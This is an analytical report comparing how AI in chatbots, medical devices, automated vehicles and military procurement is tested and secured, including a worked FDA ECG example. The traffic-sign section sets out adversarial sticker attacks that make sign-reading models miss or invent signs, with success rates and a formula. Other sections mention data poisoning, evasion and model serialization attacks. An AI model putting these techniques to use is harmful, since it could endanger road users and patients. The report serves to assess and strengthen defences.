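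Suppose the homework chatbot at first gives acceptable answers to 84% of the company's 2,000 questions. The company trains it on all of them, with a good answer to each, and the score rises to 97%. An outsider then writes 1,000 new questions on the same risks, and the chatbot scores 88%. The training has made it safer, since 88% is better than 84%, but it reaches the pass mark only on questions it was trained on.

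Monthly updates limit the problem, because new questions were not in the earlier training data. However, the company also writes those questions and the procedure for deciding whether an answer contains a forbidden risk, and it has an interest in easy questions and lenient marking. A service that scores 96% is not necessarily safer than one that scores 92%, because the second company may have written a harder test.

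These weaknesses arise because the provider controls the questions, so removing the pass mark would not fix them. An outside body could keep a secret question bank, replace questions after use and apply the same published pass marks. GB/T 45654 is compatible with this, since regulators and outside evaluators may use it as a reference. A secret bank would be expensive to maintain for more than a thousand services in several languages, but a regulator could start with the most widely used services and compare its own scores with those in the providers' filings.

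## Medical devices that contain AI

US makers of medical devices run their own tests, as Chinese providers of generative AI do, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence before most AI devices go on sale. The maker proposes acceptance criteria for its own product, and the FDA, which has no general pass mark, decides whether the criteria and the results are good enough. By July 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, according to TechTarget.

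### Which software counts as a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An exception covers some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exception does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a program that reads X-rays or heart recordings is a device even if a doctor makes the final decision. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their product is a device.

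A maker can bring a device to market through the 510(k) route by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all AI devices have used the 510(k) route.

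### What section 524B makes compulsory

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies to "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software the maker validated, installed or authorised, that can connect to the internet, and that has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The definition does not mention AI.

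*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's final guidance from February, treats a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never intended it to go online. Most AI devices therefore probably qualify.

The law requires some of the security evidence in a submission, and the guidance recommends the rest.

| Item | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
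| Plan for later vulnerabilities | How the maker will find, disclose and fix weaknesses after sale | Section 524B |
| Software bill of materials | A list of software components, including commercial and open-source ones | Section 524B |
| Security processes and updates | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security, regular updates, and urgent fixes for critical weaknesses | Section 524B |
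| Threat model | The risks across the device, the hospital network and the supply chain, with countermeasures | Guidance |
| Security test reports | The methods and results of tests, including attempts to break in | Guidance |

A maker can depart from the guidance if it satisfies the law in another way. But section 524B also lets the government decide what information it needs to verify a device's security, so leaving out a recommended test is risky. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) explains that section 524B was due to be added on 1 October 2023 to the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist, which the agency uses to turn away incomplete submissions before a full review.

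Under the guidance, makers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages. They should also consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, for example by making all the bedside monitors in a ward restart together.

The FDA asks makers to report on penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. The report should describe the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, and the scope, duration, methods and findings of the tests. Testers may be the maker's own staff, but the agency notes that some cases may need outsiders. The ETSI baseline also recommends independent testers, but doesn't require the maker to disclose how independent they were.

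According to the guidance, nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or models, so makers should assess how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness. None of this produces a probability that the device will withstand attack. Makers choose the scoring method and acceptance criteria themselves and submit both.

Binding rules also cover how device makers organise their work. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an otherwise voluntary international standard for managing the quality of medical devices, so US device makers have to follow it.

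### What the draft guidance asks of the model

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives recommendations on the AI itself. It was still a draft on 22 October 2026, when the security firm Blue Goat Cyber last reviewed its guide to the document. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources allow. That fiscal year ended in September 2026.

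The draft is not binding, but FDA reviewers already seem to be using its ideas. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI-specific security since the draft appeared. Some of these questions were about products whose only connection was a USB port.

On performance, the draft asks for the following evidence:

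- **Independent test data.** The data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and the developers should have no access to them. Three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
- **Criteria set in advance.** The maker should state what counts as success before the study and compare a 95% confidence limit with that target. A good average alone is generally not acceptable.
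- **Subgroup results.** These should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, clinical site and equipment. A subgroup need not be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the maker makes a specific claim about it.
- **Results with users.** If a doctor interprets the output, a study may need to compare doctors working with and without the device.

The maker should also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell. Otherwise it could adjust the model after seeing the test results, and the test would no longer be independent.

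The draft's security chapter lists data poisoning, evasion through adversarial examples, and drift that an attacker causes by gradually shifting a device's inputs. The minimum tests are penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers feed the device malformed data to see whether it fails. A maker could run both without testing resistance to evasion, because an adversarial example can be a well-formed file. The FDA suggests training the model on such examples as a defence, but warns that this can make it less accurate on ordinary patients.

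Drift can also happen without an attacker, for instance when a hospital's patients or equipment change. The draft recommends that makers monitor performance after sale, but the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in submissions for 510(k) devices, so the route that nearly all AI devices take has one of the weakest checks on drift. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a slow decline in accuracy may never cause anything that people recognise as a malfunction.

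### A worked example

The draft includes an invented submission for software that screens patients for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. The software analyses a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A positive result alerts the doctor that the patient may need further examination.

The maker trained the model on 30,000 patients and tested it on 25,000 others from five US health systems. Ultrasound scans of all the test patients showed that 5,000 had the disease. The software found 4,200 of them, a sensitivity of 84%. (Machine learning researchers call sensitivity "recall", but from here on "recall" means a maker's correction or withdrawal of a faulty product.) The software correctly cleared 16,600 of the 20,000 patients without the disease, a specificity of 83%. Of the 7,600 patients it flagged, 55.3% had the disease. This share is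 called the positive predictive value, or precision in machine learning.

The maker had required the lower 95% confidence limit to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value. The actual limits were 82.9% and 54.1%, so the device passed.

**A different hospital.** Suppose a clinic uses the software on a healthier population, in which 5% of patients have the disease instead of 20%. Positive predictive value depends on that share, p:

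PPV = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 168 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 136 | about 162 |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 21% |

Even if the software works as well as before, about four in five positive results at the clinic are false alarms. If fewer than about 17% of patients have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct falls below the maker's 50% target.

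Results also differed across the five test sites. At Hospital B, the positive predictive value was 51.4%. If a fifth of its patients had the disease, as in the whole sample, the lower confidence limit would be about 49%, and Hospital B alone would miss the target. The combined result does not show this, which is why the draft calls for results by site.

The test covered four models of ECG recorder, with sensitivities between 83.6% and 85.4%, and the maker authorises only those four. The study provides no evidence for other models. If sensitivity on a fifth model were 70%, the software would miss 60 of every 200 patients with the disease instead of 32. A hospital that switches to an untested model therefore needs new evidence, even though the software hasn't changed.

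The software displays an error message when a recording is too poor to analyse. The FDA warns that such a filter can discard difficult cases and make a device look more accurate than it is. It recommends recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. If the software had rejected recordings from another 250 patients with the disease, this method would give a sensitivity of 4,200 out of 5,250, or 80%.

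The example's public summary states that the maker conducted cybersecurity testing and provided the documentation, but it gives no results. A hospital could compare the sensitivity of two such products from their public summaries, but not their resistance to attack.

### Updates within limits approved in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker carry out changes that the FDA has approved in advance without a new review. Such a plan sets out what the maker will change and how it will assess each change, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Congress added these plans to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* gives non-binding advice on how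 to write them. The agency first finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

The maker of the ECG software could use a plan to add the fifth recorder. Suppose the plan requires a test on 2,000 new patients, 400 of whom have the disease, and sets the same minimum of 75% for the lower confidence limit on sensitivity. If the updated model finds 320 of the 400, sensitivity is 80% and the lower limit is about 76%, so the maker can release the update without another review. If the model finds 312, sensitivity is 78% and the lower limit is about 74%, so the maker can't release the update under the plan.

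If the maker then retrained the model and tested it on the same 2,000 patients each time, the model would eventually pass partly because it had been fitted to them, so the plan should require new test data after a failure. The EU's AI Act treats planned changes similarly.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance could leave a gap for retrained models. It lists algorithm changes among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided that the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same, and it lets makers submit less security documentation for them. This makes sense for most ordinary software, but an attacker could poison a model through its new training data without touching the architecture. A change control plan for retraining should therefore include checks on the new data.

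Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan because its outputs can vary and it has many possible uses. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the paper proposes assessing risk on two axes, one of which is how independently the device acts. The paper also warns that devices can perform worse in real use than in testing. The law firm Katten stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so makers of these devices still have no specific recommendations on evidence.

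### What happened after authorisation

A March 2025 review in the journal *Healthcare* found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before sale "frequently" perform worse in varied real-world settings, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). This finding supports the FDA's preference for test data from outside sites. A hospital would still have to measure a program's performance on its own patients to learn how much accuracy the program loses there.

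Such a local test can be imprecise. If the ECG software detected the disease in 84% of 200 patients who had it, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 89%. At the clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, a sample of 1,000 patients would include about 50 cases, and the interval for the same detection rate would be roughly 74% to 94%. The clinic could detect a severe drop in performance but not a moderate one.

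In November 2024, Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device as having no reported clinical validation, validation on past data, or a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. They estimated how the odds of a recall varied with validation, type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty.

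Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, about 10% of comparable devices without it would be.

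The study shows an association but does not prove that validation prevents recalls. A maker may have validated a device without reporting it in the public summary. The analysis also did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, although heavy use gives people more chances to notice a fault. Differences in use may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly could also play a part. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

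*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, with missing information on clinical studies associated with a higher chance of recall. This makes it less likely that the first study's result was a quirk of its analysis, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because both draw on the same regulator's devices and probably include many of the same products.

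### Devices that pass by similarity

Defenders of the system can reply that a device without a clinical study has not failed or evaded a test, because the 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people. The maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to the predicate. Many of the recalled devices never went through a clinical test, so the recall figures are not evidence that such tests work badly. Most devices were not recalled, and a trial for every low-risk product would be slow and expensive.

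The reply is correct about the law, but it makes 510(k) clearance look like weaker evidence of reliability. Two models can have the same purpose and similar average accuracy but fail on different patients because they learned from different data. Similarity to a predicate is therefore weaker evidence for a learned model than for a new version of a surgical clamp, for example. The FDA also allows an AI device to use a predicate without AI if the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

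The draft's ECG example shows how a comparison can overstate a new product's advantage. The comparison table lists the new device's sensitivity as 87%, against 82% for the predicate. But the 87% comes from data that the maker set aside while developing the model, and sensitivity in the independent test was 84%. Using that figure reduces the new device's lead from five percentage points to two.

Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance seems better for most AI devices. It would let a useful product reach patients quickly and produce evidence from the hospitals that use it, although patients would bear some of the risk in the meantime. The FDA lists its guidance on clinical data in 510(k) submissions as still in development.

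### The European rules

In the EU, the ECG software would come under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that supports diagnosis generally needs a notified body's assessment, and every device needs a clinical evaluation. However, in Europe too, the maker can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device instead of new testing. The FDA's adoption of ISO 13485 has reduced the differences in paperwork. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, notes that companies already using the standard benefit from closer alignment with EU expectations.

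The software will be high-risk under the AI Act, so from 2 August 2028 the notified body will also have to check it against the requirements of Article 15, unless the Commission limits them for medical devices. Article 15 would require the maker to address data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, whereas section 524B mentions neither.

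## Automated vehicles

In the EU and many countries outside it, a maker may not sell a new vehicle model until a government authority has checked it, a procedure called type approval. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints (a "technical service"), examines the maker's documents and tests a sample vehicle. If the authority approves the model, the maker can sell any number of vehicles of that type. The FDA mostly judges tests that device makers run themselves, whereas a vehicle authority also runs some of its own.

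Many of the rules for automated vehicles come from the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum also includes non-European countries such as China, Japan and the United States. The rules are especially important in the EU because Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to motor vehicles.

Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital. The shuttle uses a camera and a machine learning model to recognize traffic signs along the route.

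### Cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers almost every kind of road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit, a small built-in computer. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security firm VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

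Approval has two stages. In the first, the company must show the authority that it has processes for finding, treating and testing cybersecurity risks, from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.

In the second stage, the authority assesses the vehicle type. The company must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. It must then protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, alone or with the company, to verify that the company has implemented the measures it documented. It tests a sample of these measures, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high, so it is less likely to test for a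 risk that the company has underrated.

The regulation sets no numerical pass marks and requires only "appropriate and sufficient" testing by the maker. However, each authority must choose the minimum performance levels it will apply and enter them in a secure database at least 14 days before its first approval. Other authorities can object, and a UNECE working party settles disputes they cannot resolve. This should stop one lenient authority from attracting all the applicants. A hospital that buys the shuttle would not normally see the levels.

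After approval, the company must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its measures still work. If the reports or the company's response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum voted for two texts that cover how well a vehicle drives, which Regulation 155 does not. Both have the same technical requirements, and *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, another vehicle security firm, explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, and each country decides how to write the regulation into national law.

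Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an estimate of about a month for this, but under the United Nations' legal notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The shuttle company cannot obtain an approval under it before then.

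The requirements have four main parts:

- **An audited safety management system.** The company must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits.
- **A safety case.** The company must set out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Several kinds of test.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company must also show that its simulator is credible.
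- **Reporting in service.** The company must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and fit a data recorder.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, notes that the draft's performance requirements are qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group presented the texts in March 2026 and explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

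### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and supports each of these with evidence. The shuttle company's main claim might be that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk on its route. One of the smaller claims would be that it stops at all 14 stop signs.

To support that claim, the company might simulate 200,000 approaches in different light and weather, then drive 600 on a test track and 3,000 on the route with a safety driver. It also has to argue that the evidence is relevant. Even 200,000 perfect simulated stops would be weak evidence if the simulated camera produced cleaner images than the real one, so the company would compare simulated and real approaches under the same conditions. An assessor might then notice that no test included a sign half hidden by a branch and ask for more tests.

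This method has a clear advantage over a fixed list of tests, which could not cover every situation on the road. A company could also tune its vehicle to a known list, as providers can with China's question banks. Similarly, the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require documents demonstrating the absence of unreasonable risk in addition to tests, because the EU considers the systems too complex to assess by tests alone.

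The weakness of a safety case is that somebody has to decide when it is good enough, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same one. The UN benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected in comments on the draft that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. Road tests alone could hardly settle the matter, because fatal crashes are so rare that a company would need to drive an enormous number of miles to measure their rate.

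Consumer Reports also warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the maker alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. Under type approval, an authority reviews the safety case and can demand demonstrations or further tests, so the warning applies mainly to countries where makers certify their own vehicles.

### Who is driving, and where

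The duties depend on how much of the driving the system does. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance, where a person must supervise at all times. AUTOCRYPT describes two further categories in the new rules on automated driving: systems with a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, and systems without one.

| System | Who drives | Some of the maker's duties |
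|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver, with help | Demonstrate safety management to the authority every three years and report yearly during production |
| Automated, with a fallback user | The system, until it hands over | Ensure that the system checks whether the user is ready, and brings the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds |
| Automated, without a fallback user | The system | Ensure that the system can reach a safe state without human help |

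The shuttle has no fallback user, so if its camera fails, it has to reach what the rules call a mitigated risk condition by itself, for instance by stopping at the side of the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the vehicle engineers' association SAE found in April 2026 that the rules require makers to report some failures to reach this condition, but not cases in which the vehicle reaches it in an unsafe place. The maker might therefore not have to report a shuttle that stopped on a level crossing.

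The duties also depend on the operating conditions that the maker declares, which engineers call the operational design domain. The maker must describe the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The shuttle company might declare a single six-kilometre route at up to 40 km/h, without snow. It would then have to show that the shuttle recognises when snow starts to fall and responds safely, but not that the shuttle can handle motorways.

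Narrow operating conditions make an automated vehicle's safety case easier to prove, but they also limit what an approval covers. If a vehicle is approved for one route to a hospital and the hospital opens a second entrance on another street, the evidence for the old route doesn't automatically cover the new one.

### Fixed tests in China, self-certification in the United States

China's mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets out specific tests. In one, the tester sends a forged remote-control command, and the vehicle passes if it does not obey. In another, the tester scans for known software weaknesses. The vehicle fails if it has a serious weakness that a recognised industry database published more than six months earlier and the maker has not dealt with.

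Two assessors should reach the same verdict on such tests, which is an advantage over the wording "appropriate and sufficient". But both tests concern ordinary software, so a vehicle could pass them and still misread an altered sign.

In September 2025, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for driver assistance that would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. China is also writing a national regulation for automated driving based on the UN text. China's representative told the UNECE working party in January 2026 that the regulation contains additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

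In the United States, no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. Sidley noted in March 2026 that no federal regulation was specific to automated driving. US law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so a safety case does not fit easily into them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline to adopt the global text if it gives written notice of the reason. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

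NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and one of the possible chapters is on safety cases.

Federal evidence about automated vehicles comes mainly from their performance on the road. A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Consumer Reports supports the order but objects that crash counts cannot be interpreted without the number of miles driven. For example, if two companies each report 12 crashes, but one drove 2 million miles and the other 20 million, their rates are 6 and 0.6 crashes per million miles. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the reporting for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information.

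Crash reports come from real traffic, an advantage that no test before sale can match. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a weakness that nobody has yet exploited will not appear in the reports. The UN rules combine both kinds of evidence, which seems the better design if authorities have the expertise to challenge a manufacturer's safety case.

### Do the rules test the learned component?

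Regulation 155 mentions neither machine learning nor altered traffic signs. Most of the threats in Annex 5 concern servers, messages, software updates and physical ports. The closest entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The prescribed countermeasure for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not protect against someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign without touching the vehicle.

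The duty to consider "any other relevant risk" could cover altered signs. Annex 5 includes a suitable defence, comparing data from several sources, but lists it under a different threat. The shuttle could check every sign it reads against a map of the route. However, the regulation does not specifically require the company to test this.

The definition of a vehicle type also allows untested changes to the sign-reading model. Two vehicles can belong to the same type if they share the maker's designation and the essential features of their electronic architecture and external connections, so the company could retrain the model without creating a new type. It would have to notify the authority only if the change affected the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the required documents.

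The rules on automated driving test the learned component indirectly, through the vehicle's behavior. If the model misses a stop sign on the test track, the shuttle drives through and the company has to explain why. This test is meaningful because it measures what matters to passengers, which is whether the shuttle stops. However, a few hundred approaches to clean signs provide weak evidence of how the shuttle will respond to unusual signs, and no evidence of how it will respond to signs that an attacker has altered.

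ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is meant to fill part of this gap. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full international standard. It supplements the older ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as is often the case when a learned model fails.

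Under ISO/PAS 8800, a maker derives safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle. For the shuttle, the maker would start from the hazard of driving through a junction without stopping, set a limit on missed stop signs, and then set requirements for the training data (such as enough examples of signs at dusk) and for tests of the model. The maker combines the results into an assurance argument, which can become part of the safety case. The specification is voluntary and leaves the numerical limits to the maker. It mainly covers safety, while ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that makers commonly use for Regulation 155, covers security.

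According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE plans to revise its automated driving rules, with final draft amendments due by January 2029. It also reports that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to add a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such failures are a particular danger with learned components because, if every shuttle runs the same model, a deceptive sign that causes an error in one is likely to cause it in all of them.

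### What happened when researchers altered traffic signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence that machine learning models that read road signs are vulnerable to attack. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern calculated to make a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The model made this error in 100% of the images from a stationary camera and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. It read the sign correctly in every frame without the stickers.

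The researchers had large advantages as attackers in this experiment. They had built the model and used full knowledge of it to design the stickers. They also cut the sign out of each image by hand before giving it to the model. When they cropped the images at random instead, the average success rate was 70%. The car carried only a smartphone, and they did not test any vehicle's own system.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently deceived the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving, but this result may not apply to other cars.

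Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four commercial car models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They assumed that an attacker cannot inspect the car's software, so they designed stickers to fool publicly available AI models, hoping the stickers would also fool the cars. This threat model is more realistic than the one in the first sticker experiment.

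The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that try to hide a sign, including RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues. They designed each attack against two public models and tested it on the stop signs and 25 mph signs that each car could read, which gave 30 combinations. They drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

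The attack worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar research models.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar research models | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
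| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best laboratory record failed on every car, while one version of RP2, which had the worst record, hid the stop sign from one car every time. With only three runs, however, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate as high as about 63% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

### Why a test of the model can mislead in both directions

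Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the researchers hid the sign for a minute. This likely explains many of the failures, because an attack meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

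Suppose an attack has the same chance x of success at each of m separate moments. Then

P(hide a real sign) = xᵐ and P(create a false sign) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 50% and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time but creates a false one about 97% of the time. A laboratory test that averaged over images would give 50% for both. That result would greatly overstate the risk of a missed stop sign and understate the risk of a false one, which could make a vehicle brake suddenly in traffic. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 97% figure comes from the formula.

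The formula also suggests that the slow test speed favoured the cars. If a car can read a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to detect it, it has m = d/(vt) chances to detect the sign. With a distance of 30 metres and a detection time of one second, that gives about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 35 mph. An attack that works 80% of the time on each chance would hide the sign in about 5% of approaches at 5 mph and 65% at 35 mph.

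Memory cannot explain all the results, because the car without it resisted every attack and two attacks deceived a car that had it. The formula also treats each moment as independent, but the same stickers are on the sign throughout the approach, so a model that misreads the sign once is likely to misread it again. Real hiding attacks may therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts.

When a sign was missing from the dashboard, the human drivers of these cars could still see it on the road and stop. The shuttle has no driver, so its safety would depend on whether its other sensors and its map corrected the error. To find out, a tester would have to put stickers on a sign, run the shuttle towards it at normal speed and record whether it stops.

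Under Regulation 155, an approval authority tests only the measures that the manufacturer has documented. If the manufacturer never listed altered road signs as a risk, the authority would have no measure against them to test and would first have to reject the risk assessment as incomplete.

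## Security and testing rules for AI bought by the US military

Companies can sell automated vehicles and most other AI products without approval from any US authority. But the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can set requirements for the systems it uses, because as a customer it can refuse to buy those that don't meet them.

Different rules cover the security and the testing of AI bought by the US military. For example, a company might sell the Army software that finds armoured vehicles in drone images, using a model the company trained and runs on its own servers. The Army needs to know whether anyone has stolen or altered the model, which is a security question, and whether the model finds the vehicles, which is a testing question.

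### How a contract binds a supplier

The department already checks contractors' security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under a rule that took effect in November 2025, a contract involving sensitive government information must state which CMMC level the contractor needs, according to *CMMC Goes Live*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. A company without that status can't win the contract. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

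At Level 1, which covers basic contract information, the contractor assesses itself every year. Level 2 covers more sensitive unclassified information, which might include the Army's drone images. The contract specifies whether the contractor or an outside assessor does the Level 2 assessment. At Level 3, a government team does the assessment.

Level 2 requires the contractor to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements that is otherwise voluntary for private companies. A contractor that falsely claims to meet them risks a lawsuit for defrauding the government. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November settlement with two related aerospace companies. The government alleged that they had failed to implement required controls and submitted inaccurate assessments, but did not identify any cyberattack or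 data breach.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have expanded outside assessments from 10 November. It argued that the scheme conflicted with its need to expand the supplier base quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that in September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts too. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain.

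The department cited estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor and $388,600 if it can assess itself, so self-assessment would save only about a third. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objected that compliance is a check at a single point in time, a limitation that self-assessment shares.

Small contractors want a narrower scheme. At a House hearing on 18 November, they said that unclear marking of sensitive information forces them to protect more information than necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The department's task force had outlined reforms in October (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the pause was still in place.

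The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assesses the computers on which a contractor keeps sensitive information. It would help the Army judge whether the contractor protects its files, but it does not test whether the contractor's software works, for example whether it correctly recognises a tank.

### AI security in the 2026 defence law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual US defence policy law. In the version for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, Section 1512 covers AI security for the whole Department of Defense and Section 1513 covers it for contractors.

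Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats including prompt injection and model serialization attacks, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). In a serialization attack, someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when a user loads the file.

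The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but their stated aim is to protect systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. The Army's image software, for example, could miss half the tanks even if nobody had tampered with it. The department also had to review its own practices and report the results to Congress by 31 August 2026.

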